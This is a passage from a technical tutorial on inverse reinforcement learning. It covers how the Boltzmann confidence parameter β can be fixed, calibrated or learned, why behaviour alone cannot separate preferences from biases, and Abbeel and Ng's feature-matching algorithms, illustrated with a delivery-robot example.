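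IRL papers often cap the rewards instead, which reveals less about β. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the gap between A and B is at most 2, so an expert who picks A 80% of the time must have a β of at least 0.69. The cap sets no upper limit on β, because a larger β with a smaller gap can produce the same 80%.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the designer can require the weight vector $w$ to have length 1. Suppose one-step choices identify $\beta w$ as (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so β = 5 and $w$ = (0.6, 0.8). The constraint gives β a definite value, but that value combines the strength of the expert's preferences with the expert's consistency. It also depends on the units. If the first feature is a distance in metres and the designer switches to centimetres, the first entry of $\beta w$ drops from 3 to 0.03 and β falls from 5 to about 4, although the expert's behaviour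 is the same. Brown and Niekum's finding that values up to 10 gave reliable bounds therefore depends on their features and on the size at which they fixed the weights.

### Estimating ratios of β

Comparing the consistency of two people is easier if they share a reward. Suppose each of them chooses between A and B a hundred times, and the first picks A 80 times while the second picks it 94 times. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 2.75. Both numbers are β times the same gap, so the gap cancels:

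$$\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1} = \frac{2.75}{1.39} \approx 2.0$$

A 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.2. The result does not depend on the size of the gap, but the gap cannot be zero. If both people pick A half the time, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

A second pair of options gives a partial check on whether the two people share a reward. If the first person prefers C to D 60% of the time, the second should do so about 69% of the time. If the second person clearly preferred D, that would show that their rewards differ. However, a person who cares twice as much about everything would pass this check and look twice as consistent.

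Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) build on this assumption of a shared reward in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. Their learner chooses when to ask which of several teachers, who want the same thing but differ in β and in the cost of asking them. They also give a procedure for estimating the teachers' β from preference data. They note that several well-known projects that trained language models on human feedback assumed a single teacher, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

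Treating a mixed group as one teacher distorts the learned reward. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of different ones. Suppose half the teachers have β = 4 and the rest answer at random. The better option then gets 74% of the votes when the reward gap between the options is 1, and 75% when it is 2. A single β fitted to the 74% predicts 89% for the larger gap, so a learner that sees 75% would conclude that the second gap is barely larger than the first.

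The same reasoning applies when one person gives several kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues use separate values of β for demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, but a single reward for all three. In economics, *Nested logit* (2026) deals with people who choose in stages, first a group of options and then one option within it. Each group has its own scale, but researchers need to fix only one scale, however many stages there are.

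Ratios are no longer enough if β can differ from feature to feature, as it does in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where a demonstrator may pay attention to some features and neglect others. If each β multiplies the weight of its own feature, a single set of demonstrations identifies only the product of the two, so a feature that the person overlooked looks the same as one the person does not care about. The robot in that paper asks for new demonstrations with attention to particular features. Its designers assign those features a high β instead of estimating it, which in effect assumes that people attend to what the robot asks about.

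### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from planning

So far we have assumed that the Boltzmann model is correct, but demonstrations alone cannot confirm this. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any positive β, we can set $Q^*(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)/\beta$. If the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, ValueWalk's formula from the previous section turns these Q-values into a reward that explains the policy perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about the maximum-entropy model, and adds that the recovered reward may not be the expert's own if the expert does not behave as the model assumes.

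A one-step choice shows how wrong the recovered reward can be. If β = 1 and A is worth 1.39 more than B, the model predicts that the expert picks A 80% of the time. If β = −1 and A is worth 1.39 less than B, it makes the same prediction. In the second case the expert wants B and usually fails to choose it. A machine that wanted to help would fetch A in one case and B in the other, and no number of observed choices would tell it which to fetch. (With several steps, reversing the sign of β is not enough on its own, because $Q^*$ assumes good choices later on. The expert would have to plan for the lowest reward at every step.)

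Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. The learner knows the policy perfectly but sees nothing else, so further observation cannot help it. Every possible reward fits that policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always outputs the same behaviour. They regard the unknown scale of the reward as unproblematic, but an unknown planner is much worse. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

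Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help choose among the pairs of planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs both parts. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and uses a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so every human mistake counts as a perfect choice. In a later talk, Armstrong described such explanations as "humans are fully rational".

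A description of someone's real preferences and biases is probably longer, because it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate and why the effect seems to be weaker for wine. A follow-up post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues more briefly that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so some of that information has to come from elsewhere.

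The original paper presents this part of the argument as an informal conjecture, and it is open to doubt. People's behaviour may be complicated because biased planning and real preferences produce it. In that case, the shortest program for the behaviour might compute the preferences and biases along the way, and the true planner and reward would be about as simple a pair as the absurd ones. But the sign problem would remain, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its opposite are almost equally simple.

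Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as reasonable planning. One such assumption is that β must be positive. According to another follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, these assumptions can be short even when the preferences are complicated.

Observing the person's reasoning could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could observe Alice's reasoning, and was sure what its parts meant, could tell which reward she had.

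### Learning how the demonstrator plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions help in practice. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. In one version, the learner also knew the true reward for some tasks. In the other, it knew none of the rewards but assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal.

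The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned optimally. Five others were biased: two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. Adding Boltzmann noise to each of these six agents gave six more. The learner modelled the demonstrator with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy.

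With known rewards, the learner trained the network on 7,000 tasks and then held it fixed while inferring the rewards of 1,000 others. Without known rewards, it trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect if it planned for the inferred reward.

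| Model of the demonstrator | Average score over the 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network that starts near optimal and then adjusts | 86.4% |
| Network that adjusts from a random start | 2.6% |
| Exact planner for an optimal agent | 71.9% |

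Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong one. The network with a random start ran into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and its rewards were worthless, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. On grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with worthless rewards.

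Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the networks planned imprecisely. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their detailed results support that only for demonstrators without noise. When Boltzmann noise was added to an otherwise optimal demonstrator's choices, the exact planner scored 9% and both learned planners scored 91%. The comparison does not include an exact planner with the right amount of noise, so it is unclear how much of the learned planners' advantage came from learning biases rather than from learning, in effect, a suitable β.

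In a podcast interview with Filan, Shah said the score depended mostly on finding the single best square, so a high score does not mean the learner got the rest of the reward right. He had expected the known rewards to help much more than they did. By then he mostly agreed that the Boltzmann model is a reasonable choice, though a learner using it tends to treat a systematic mistake as a preference. He was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He thought it more promising to build assistants that also ask people what they want.

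A bias that the learner knows about can even make demonstrations more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a learner can't infer anything about the rewards from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows the person is an optimist can tell from the direction which reward the person prefers.

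## Methods for setting or learning the confidence parameter

Demonstrations determine only the product of the confidence parameter β and the reward, so any method for setting β needs something else, such as a convention, a task with a known reward, a prior or a second demonstrator.

### A fixed value

Most researchers choose a value for β in advance. Ghosal and colleagues point out that many papers leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, and that others use one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. The learner then computes the posterior as usual and returns a reward without estimating β, so a bad choice goes unnoticed.

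Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a poorly chosen β affects the learned policy. Their simulated expert moved around a 24 × 24 grid and chose at random among all actions with a value within ε of the best. With β fixed at 1, the learned policy lost the least value at an intermediate ε and lost more when ε was smaller (a more careful expert) or larger (a less careful one). Maximum-entropy IRL, which finds the most random policy that matches the expert's average features, did better than the fixed β when ε was small and worse when ε was large.

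A designer can also use held-out demonstrations to choose among several values of β. The learner sets some demonstrations aside, fits the reward to the rest at each candidate β, and keeps the β that gives the held-out actions the highest probability. Suppose the gap between A and B has a Gaussian prior with σ = 1, the expert picks A in eight of ten training choices, and the learner uses the most probable gap. The predicted share of A then rises from 50% towards 80% as β increases. If the expert picks A in seven of ten held-out choices, the best β is 0.92, because the prediction is then exactly 70%. If the expert picks A in eight of them, no finite β is best, because a higher β always brings the prediction closer to 80%.

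So changing one choice out of ten moves the estimate from 0.92 to infinity, and the estimate still depends on the assumed σ. In effect, the method sets how strongly the prior pulls predictions towards indifference. That helps with prediction, but the estimate is a poor guide to how carefully the expert chooses unless something else, such as the robot's known delivery reward, fixes the reward scale.

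### Calibration on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues fix the scale by telling people what to want. They give a person a known reward function $r'$, collect the person's choices $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and look for the β that makes those choices most likely:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_{i} \Big[\beta\, r'(c_i) - \ln \sum_{c} \exp(\beta\, r'(c))\Big]$$

The inner sum runs over the options available to the person. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero shows that $\hat\beta$ is the value at which a simulated Boltzmann chooser earns the same average reward as the real person. For demonstrations, long-run Q-values replace $r'$. The learner then keeps $\hat\beta$ fixed while it infers an unknown reward from new feedback.

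For the delivery robot, the designer could ask the owner to steer as if each wet step on carpet had a reward of −1. Going round then has a value 0.819 higher than crossing. If the owner goes round on eight of ten wet days, the log-odds of going round are 1.39, so β is 1.39/0.819, or about 1.7. If the owner goes round on all ten days, the estimate of β is infinite, so a short calibration can make a careful but fallible owner look perfect.

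In a simulation the designer knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and can skip the sampling. Ghosal and colleagues then choose the Boltzmann policy closest to $\pi$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as one predicts the other worse:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\beta,\theta}) = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{\xi} \pi(\xi) \sum_{t} \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\beta,\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

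Here $\theta$ denotes the known reward weights and $\xi$ a trajectory. To compute the sum, one treats the logarithm as a reward and calculates how much of it $\pi$ collects. A search over a single number then gives the β that calibration would reach with unlimited data.

The simulations used a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the four values formed a unit vector. Each simulated person gave five responses for each of four calibration rewards, then five for a new reward. The fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average. When the person chose badly, the policy learned with this β was much better than the one learned with β = 1 and about as good as the one learned with the true β.

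Carrying β over to a new task assumes that the person cares as much about the new reward as about the calibration reward. This holds in the simulations because every reward vector has length 1. An owner who is told to imagine a penalty may care less about imaginary points than about the carpet, and would then choose more carefully at home than in the calibration.

Real people also make systematic mistakes, so Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with biased simulated people. Fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted or paid attention mainly to the most intense moment of a trajectory. With both biases at once, the learner lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour at β = 1, 11% with a fitted β, and 5% when it was given the exact biases. The margins of error were 8 to 12 percentage points, so the difference between the last two figures may be noise. Fitting β did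 not help when the person was too optimistic or too pessimistic about their chances, because the best β then varied from one reward to the next and a value from the calibration tasks did not transfer well.

When the simulated person was extremely short-sighted, the fitted β hardly varied and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, but the learner still did worse than one given the correct model of this bias. Nearly all candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well, so a better β could not have helped the learner choose among them.

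In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the grid at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed no key. Comparisons had no time limit. For each person, the researchers fitted β on four rewards and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 tests in total. The fitted β did better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02). For comparisons, where people chose nearly optimally, there was no clear difference (p = 0.34).

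The benefit was largest when the learner could select the type of feedback (p = 0.0001). If the test treated all 35 results as independent, these p-values are too small, since each person contributed five results. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because β affects both which feedback the learner selects and how it interprets that feedback. A careless person giving a demonstration has many possible actions and will often choose an uninformative one. A comparison leaves few options, so at a low β it can be more informative than a demonstration, even if the person is equally careless in both.

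The main difficulty with calibration is getting someone to adopt a reward function. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a driving simulator where a similar approach worked. It is less clear how to calibrate people whose behaviour was recorded years ago.

### Guessing too low or too high

When a designer cannot calibrate β, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. In their simulations, overestimating β led to clearly worse policies, while underestimating it did them little harm. Underestimating β did make the estimated reward weights less accurate, so the advice is safer for a designer who wants a good policy than for one who wants to know the reward.

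They explain the asymmetry with three propositions. According to the most useful one, a choice that is worse than the best option by $\Delta$ has probability at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ under the true reward. For an owner with a penalty of 1 who crosses the carpet on a wet day, this bound is 44% at β = 1 and 0.03% at β = 10. This is why a single crossing could reverse the learner's conclusion in the earlier example.

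Another proposition is that the learner grows more confident as β rises. The proof compares β = 0 with the limit of very large β for a single choice. With several conflicting choices, confidence does not always rise steadily. In the earlier case of one crossing in ten wet days, the posterior narrowed, widened and narrowed again as β rose.

The remaining proposition, that a perfect person's true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at every β, is not true in general. Its proof leaves out the sum over options, as Ramachandran and Amir did in 2007. Suppose a red tile is worth 0.6 and a blue tile 0.8, and a perfect chooser picks blue. At β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 55%. A reward of −0.71 for red and 0.71 for blue has the same length and gives it 80%, so the true reward is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. However, with $n$ options, the true reward always gives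 a perfect choice a probability of at least $1/n$, so a low β cannot rule out the true reward.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with QVIRL, their method for approximating the posterior over Q-values. QVIRL estimates a mean $\mu_a$ for each action's Q-value and a standard deviation $\sigma_{aa'}$ for the difference between two actions. It predicts the expert's choice with the approximation

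$$P(a \mid s) \approx \left[\sum_{a'} \exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + 3\beta^2 \sigma_{aa'}^2/\pi^2}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. Suppose there are two actions, their means differ by 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is also 1. The predicted probability of the better action is 71% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 10, and it stays at 86% however high β goes, because the learner is unsure which action is better. Training raises the predicted probability of the demonstrated actions and penalises a reward posterior that strays far from the prior.

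To test the effect of a wrong β, they picked four values that produced clearly different behaviour on small grids, from random to optimal. They simulated an expert at each value and fitted QVIRL to each expert under all four values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They then compared how much probability the expert and the learner gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner matched the expert most closely when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it really was. Overall, a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate.

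The study's result may depend as much on the prior as on β, because halving β has the same effect on predictions as halving the scale of the prior on rewards. After a single demonstration, a learner has good reason to keep its predictions close to indifference, whoever the expert is. A more cautious prior with the true β might therefore have worked equally well. The score also measures how well the learner predicts the expert, not the loss in true reward that Ghosal and colleagues measured.

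### A prior on β

A Bayesian learner can treat β as one more unknown. It gives β a prior of its own and updates β and the reward together:

$$P(R, \beta \mid D) \propto P(R)\, P(\beta) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s_i, a_i; R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s_i, a'; R))}$$

With a short list of candidates, the learner can calculate this directly. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) does so in the simpler of its two methods. The robot's learner could consider penalties of 0.1 and 1 and β values of 1 and 10, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The owner goes round on nine of ten wet days and crosses on the other. The next ten days are dry, and the owner crosses on eight of them.

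| Penalty | β | After the wet days | After the dry days as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7% | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 29% |

After the wet days, a penalty of 1 has a probability of 83%, which is between the 92% given by a fixed β of 1 and the 17% given by a fixed β of 10. The dry days contain no direct evidence about wet carpet, but they lower this probability to 65% because the delivery reward is known, which makes them informative about β. An owner who usually takes the slightly better route on dry days is probably careful, and a careful owner who once crossed the carpet with wet wheels probably doesn't mind wet carpet much.

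This method works only if the list contains values close to the true ones. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which searches a continuous range for the best pair. In their simulations, joint inference reduced errors by about two orders of magnitude on average, compared with learners that made incorrect assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise.

They use a uniform prior, and an upper limit on the reward weights helps to set the scale. Their β is a temperature, the inverse of the confidence parameter. A uniform prior on the temperature therefore favours low confidence values, which describe careless experts. For example, if the temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the confidence parameter has a 50% chance of lying between 0.5 and 1, although it can take any value above 0.5.

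Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had already sampled from the joint posterior in 2011. They gave β a gamma prior, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, and repeated four steps:

1. Draw a reward function from its prior and a β from the gamma prior.
2. Compute the Boltzmann policy for that pair.
3. Compute the probability of the demonstrations under the policy.
4. Compare this probability with the current pair's, and accept or reject the new pair by the same rule as PolicyWalk.

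(Step 4 of the printed algorithm has "max" instead of "min", so it would accept every pair.) The output is a collection of pairs that represents the posterior. In the experiments, each reward was the probability of receiving one unit, and this probability was drawn from a Beta distribution. A reward prior of this form restricts rewards to between 0 and 1. That range and the gamma prior together fix the scale.

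They tested the sampler on randomly generated problems with 10 to 200 states and on random mazes. The learner estimated the reward and then followed the best policy for that estimate. It clearly outperformed the expert under the expert's own reward, even when the expert was nearly perfect, because it copied the expert's goal without the noise. But the expert followed the Boltzmann model that the learner assumed, and the published results give the loss of the policies rather than the error in β. The sampler also draws each new pair from the prior, independently of the current one. As demonstrations accumulate, few such pairs will fit, so the method should slow down on problems with many unknown rewards.

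Choi and Kim used gradient ascent to search for the single most probable pair of reward weights and confidence parameter $\beta$, rather than estimating the full posterior. Their gamma prior on $\beta$ has density $e^{-\beta}$. Each reward weight has a normal prior whose unknown mean and precision have their own prior. Averaging over the mean and precision gives each weight $R_d$ a density proportional to $(1 + R_d^2/4)^{-3/2}$, which favours weights near zero but allows large ones.

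Both priors therefore affect the scale. The prior on β lowers β, while the prior on the rewards shrinks the weights towards zero, which raises β. If the data fix the product of β and a single weight at ln 4, the most probable pair is β = 0.99 with a weight of 1.40. If there are a hundred weights and the product of β and each weight is ln 4, the most probable combination is β = 5.2 with weights of 0.27. In both cases, the expert has an 80% chance of picking the better option in each choice. The estimate of β is five times higher only because the prior on the rewards now applies to a hundred weights instead of one.

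Averaging over the rewards removes this effect, and the most probable β with a hundred weights is then 0.97. A method that instead searches for the best single pair can make an expert look more reliable just because the designer used more features. Choi and Kim report that their estimate of β rose far above 1 with perfect experts, which they attribute to the absence of mistakes. Their model had 144 weights on a 24 × 24 grid, so the number of weights may also have contributed.

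For experts who chose at random among nearly optimal actions, the hierarchical model's policies lost less value at every ε than those learned with β fixed at 1 or with maximum-entropy IRL. For experts who planned only a few steps ahead, its policies were better than those learned with the fixed β and about as good as those from maximum-entropy IRL. But the model learned the prior on the rewards as well as β, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning β.

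They also tested the hierarchical model on San Francisco taxi routes, using 1,861 trips over a network of 20,518 road segments. It predicted turns and routes better than the alternatives, including a model with a fixed β. This is evidence that the model predicts well, but nobody knows the drivers' true rewards or β, so it remains unclear whether the model separated rewards from β correctly.

### A separate β for each demonstrator

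Recordings from many people usually mix skilled and unskilled demonstrators. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator $i$ a confidence parameter $\beta_i$ and a bias $\varepsilon_i$. The bias is the difference between the weights the person acts on and the true weights $\theta$. The person then chooses according to

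$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q^{\text{soft}}(s, a;\, \theta + \varepsilon_i)\big)$$

The "soft" Q-value assumes that the person accounts for their own future randomness when planning. An earlier method by Beliaev and others also estimated expertise, but it learned a policy directly from states and actions, without using the dynamics. It also treated demonstrators as noisy experts without biases.

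The new method, IRLEED, needs to know who gave which demonstration. It fits $\theta$, every $\varepsilon_i$ and every $\beta_i$ together by maximum likelihood. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the feature totals in demonstrator $i$'s recordings and those that the model predicts. The slopes of the log-likelihood are then

$$\nabla_\theta = \sum_i \beta_i d_i, \qquad \nabla_{\varepsilon_i} = \beta_i d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_i} = (\theta + \varepsilon_i) \cdot d_i$$

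A mismatch between the model's predictions and a demonstrator's behavior moves the shared weights four times as far when $\beta_i = 4$ as the same mismatch does when $\beta_i = 1$. IRLEED raises $\beta_i$ when the demonstrator collects more of their perceived reward than the model predicts, and lowers it when they collect less. Calibration uses the same matching rule, but with a reward the designer knows.

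Each person's demonstrations determine only the product $u_i = \beta_i(\theta + \varepsilon_i)$, so for any $\theta$ the learner can choose biases $\varepsilon_i$ that reproduce every $u_i$ exactly. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true $\theta$ maximises the likelihood and note that the maximiser is not unique. If nothing restricts the biases, every $\theta$ maximises it.

Something besides the likelihood therefore has to select $\theta$, such as a penalty on large biases or the starting point of the search. Take plain gradient ascent with every $\beta_i$ held at 1, all weights starting at zero and equal step sizes. The slope for $\theta$ is the sum of the slopes for the biases, so $\theta$ always equals the sum of the biases. With $N$ demonstrators, the search ends at

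$$\theta = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_i u_i$$

which is close to the average of what the demonstrators seem to want. Careful people have larger $u_i$ and so count for more. But if most of the demonstrators share a bias, it ends up in $\theta$, and the few people without it appear to be the biased ones. Setting all biases to zero removes this freedom. The demonstrations can then determine the ratios between the β values, as in the earlier comparison of two people with a shared reward, but the overall scale still needs an anchor.

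A learner could also let β vary from state to state, since people are more careful in some situations than in others. In the earlier example, the owner's choices on dry days gave β = 10, and with that value, the choices on wet days gave a penalty of 0.33. If the owner hurries in the rain and β drops to 2 on wet days, the same wet-day choices imply a penalty of 1.3. If β could take any value in each state, the learner could infer which route the owner prefers on wet days but not how strongly. To learn more, it would have to assume that the β values of different states are related, for instance that β depends only on how crowded the building is.

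### Learning β in larger problems

Methods can infer β together with the reward on problems well beyond toy size if a single best estimate is enough. Choi and Kim's taxi network had a hundred times as many states as the largest problem that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis sampled, though its reward used only a few road and turn features. IRLEED can represent the reward and the biases with neural networks, and Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it in continuous environments. Neither method provides a posterior over β, so a cautious planner would have no measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

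QVIRL estimates uncertainty about rewards, even from raw pixels, but the designer has to supply the confidence parameter β. Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring β along with the Q-values to future work.

Learning β jointly with the rewards would take more than adding one parameter. In Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task, QVIRL already learns the width of the reward prior from the demonstrations. If β were also free, doubling all the rewards and the prior's width while halving β would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. Only the prior's fixed mean of −1 would distinguish the two solutions. A joint version would need a fixed prior width or a reward of known size, such as the robot's delivery reward.

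## Feature expectations and the rewards they cannot represent

Even a well-chosen β does not help if none of the rewards the learner considers is the right one. Abbeel and Ng's method isolates this problem because it has no β and does not model the expert's individual choices. It only compares how much of each feature the expert and the learner accumulate over time. Like several other early methods that *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-selected features.

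### Why matching features matches performance

If the reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, the weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum in the definition of a policy's value:

$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. When the delivery robot crosses the carpet on a wet day, its wheels are wet at the entrance and on the carpet, so the total for "wheels wet" is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The total for "on carpet" is 0.9, and the total for the delivery is 0.81. Under any linear reward, the trip's value is $1.9w_1 + 0.9w_2 + 0.81w_3$, regardless of what else happened on the way.

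A learner whose feature expectations equal the expert's therefore earns the same value for every possible $w$. If the match is only approximate, the loss is still small. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which gives

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

whenever $\mu(\pi)$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$. The learner estimates $\mu_E$ by averaging over demonstrations. It does not need to know $w$, and the expert does not need to be optimal, though a learner that matches a poor expert will perform poorly too.

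### Two algorithms for finding a match

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms, both of which guess a reward, solve for its best policy and use the result to improve the guess. The max-margin version works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
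4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection does almost as well as the expert under the true weights, but the algorithm does not identify which one. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its policies' feature expectations, and some mixture comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.

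The projection version replaces step 2 with a simpler calculation. It tracks one point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. A feature's weight is positive if the mixture has less of it than the expert and negative if it has more. After finding the best policy for these weights, the algorithm moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ to that policy's feature expectations.

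With $k$ features, both versions stop after at most

$$O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that the projection version is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general procedure from 1956 for minimising convex functions. This let them borrow a known improvement, which takes weight away from earlier policies that no longer help. The number of iterations then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the improved version also did better in their experiments.

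### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on a grid of 128 × 128 cells divided into 64 square regions. Each region had its own feature, and about one in ten carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The two versions converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly faster. The learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more or never came close.

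The theoretical guarantee requires far more data than the experiment suggests is needed: about ten million demonstrations on this grid to come within 1% of the largest possible value with 95% confidence. But the test also favored the learner. The learner knew the dynamics, which the copying methods did not use. Its score was the value of the best policy in the returned collection, and identifying that policy requires knowing the true reward. Most importantly, the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, so the experiment could not show what happens when it isn't.

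In the driving experiment described earlier, the learner had 15 features: five for the car's lane or side of the road, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. When the demonstrator tried to hit other cars, he was in collision 11.7% of the time, and the learned policy was in collision 13.3% of the time. He spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learned policy spent 32%. The learned policy's driving style was recognisable, though its feature expectations did not closely match the demonstrator's.

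A collision depends on both the driver's position and another car's. If the features had listed these positions separately, no weighted sum of the features could have penalised collisions. The linear reward worked partly because Abbeel and Ng knew which combination of positions mattered and made it a feature, the distance to a car in the driver's own lane.

### Equal features at different costs

The delivery robot's designer didn't know that. Suppose the robot also patrols a floor with four spots, one for each combination of wet or dry wheels and carpet or tiles. It can choose any spot at every step, and the patrol never ends. As before, the owner minds only wet wheels on carpet. Policies A and B choose among the spots at random with these probabilities:

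| Spot | Reward per step | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet wheels on carpet | −1 | 50% | 0% |
| Wet wheels on tiles | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Dry wheels on carpet | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Dry wheels on tiles | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Under both policies, the wheels are wet half the time and on carpet half the time, so the average features are (0.5, 0.5). Policy A incurs an average penalty of 0.5 per step, while B incurs none.

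The projection algorithm can turn a demonstration of B into a policy as bad as A. Suppose the owner demonstrates B and the learner starts with a policy that always stays on dry tiles, with average features (0, 0). The owner has more of both features, so $w$ = (0.5, 0.5), and the best policy for these weights stays on wet carpet, with features (1, 1). An equal mixture of the two policies matches the owner's average features exactly, so the algorithm stops. The robot then spends half its runs entirely on wet carpet. If the learner had started on wet tiles instead, it would have added dry carpet and ended with a mixture that never enters wet carpet. Both mixtures have the same average features, so which one the algorithm returns depends on the random starting policy. A designer who inspected the policies could reject the one on wet carpet, but only by knowing what the owner minds.

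Abbeel and Ng anticipated that the reward might not be exactly linear. They write it as $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) + r(s)$, where $r$ is the part that the features miss, and state that the learner then does worse than the expert by no more than the order of the largest error, $O(\|r\|_\infty)$. We can check this on the patrol. With an intercept, which adds the same amount to every policy's value, the best linear fit to the owner's reward is

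$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac12\,\text{wet} - \tfrac12\,\text{carpet}$$

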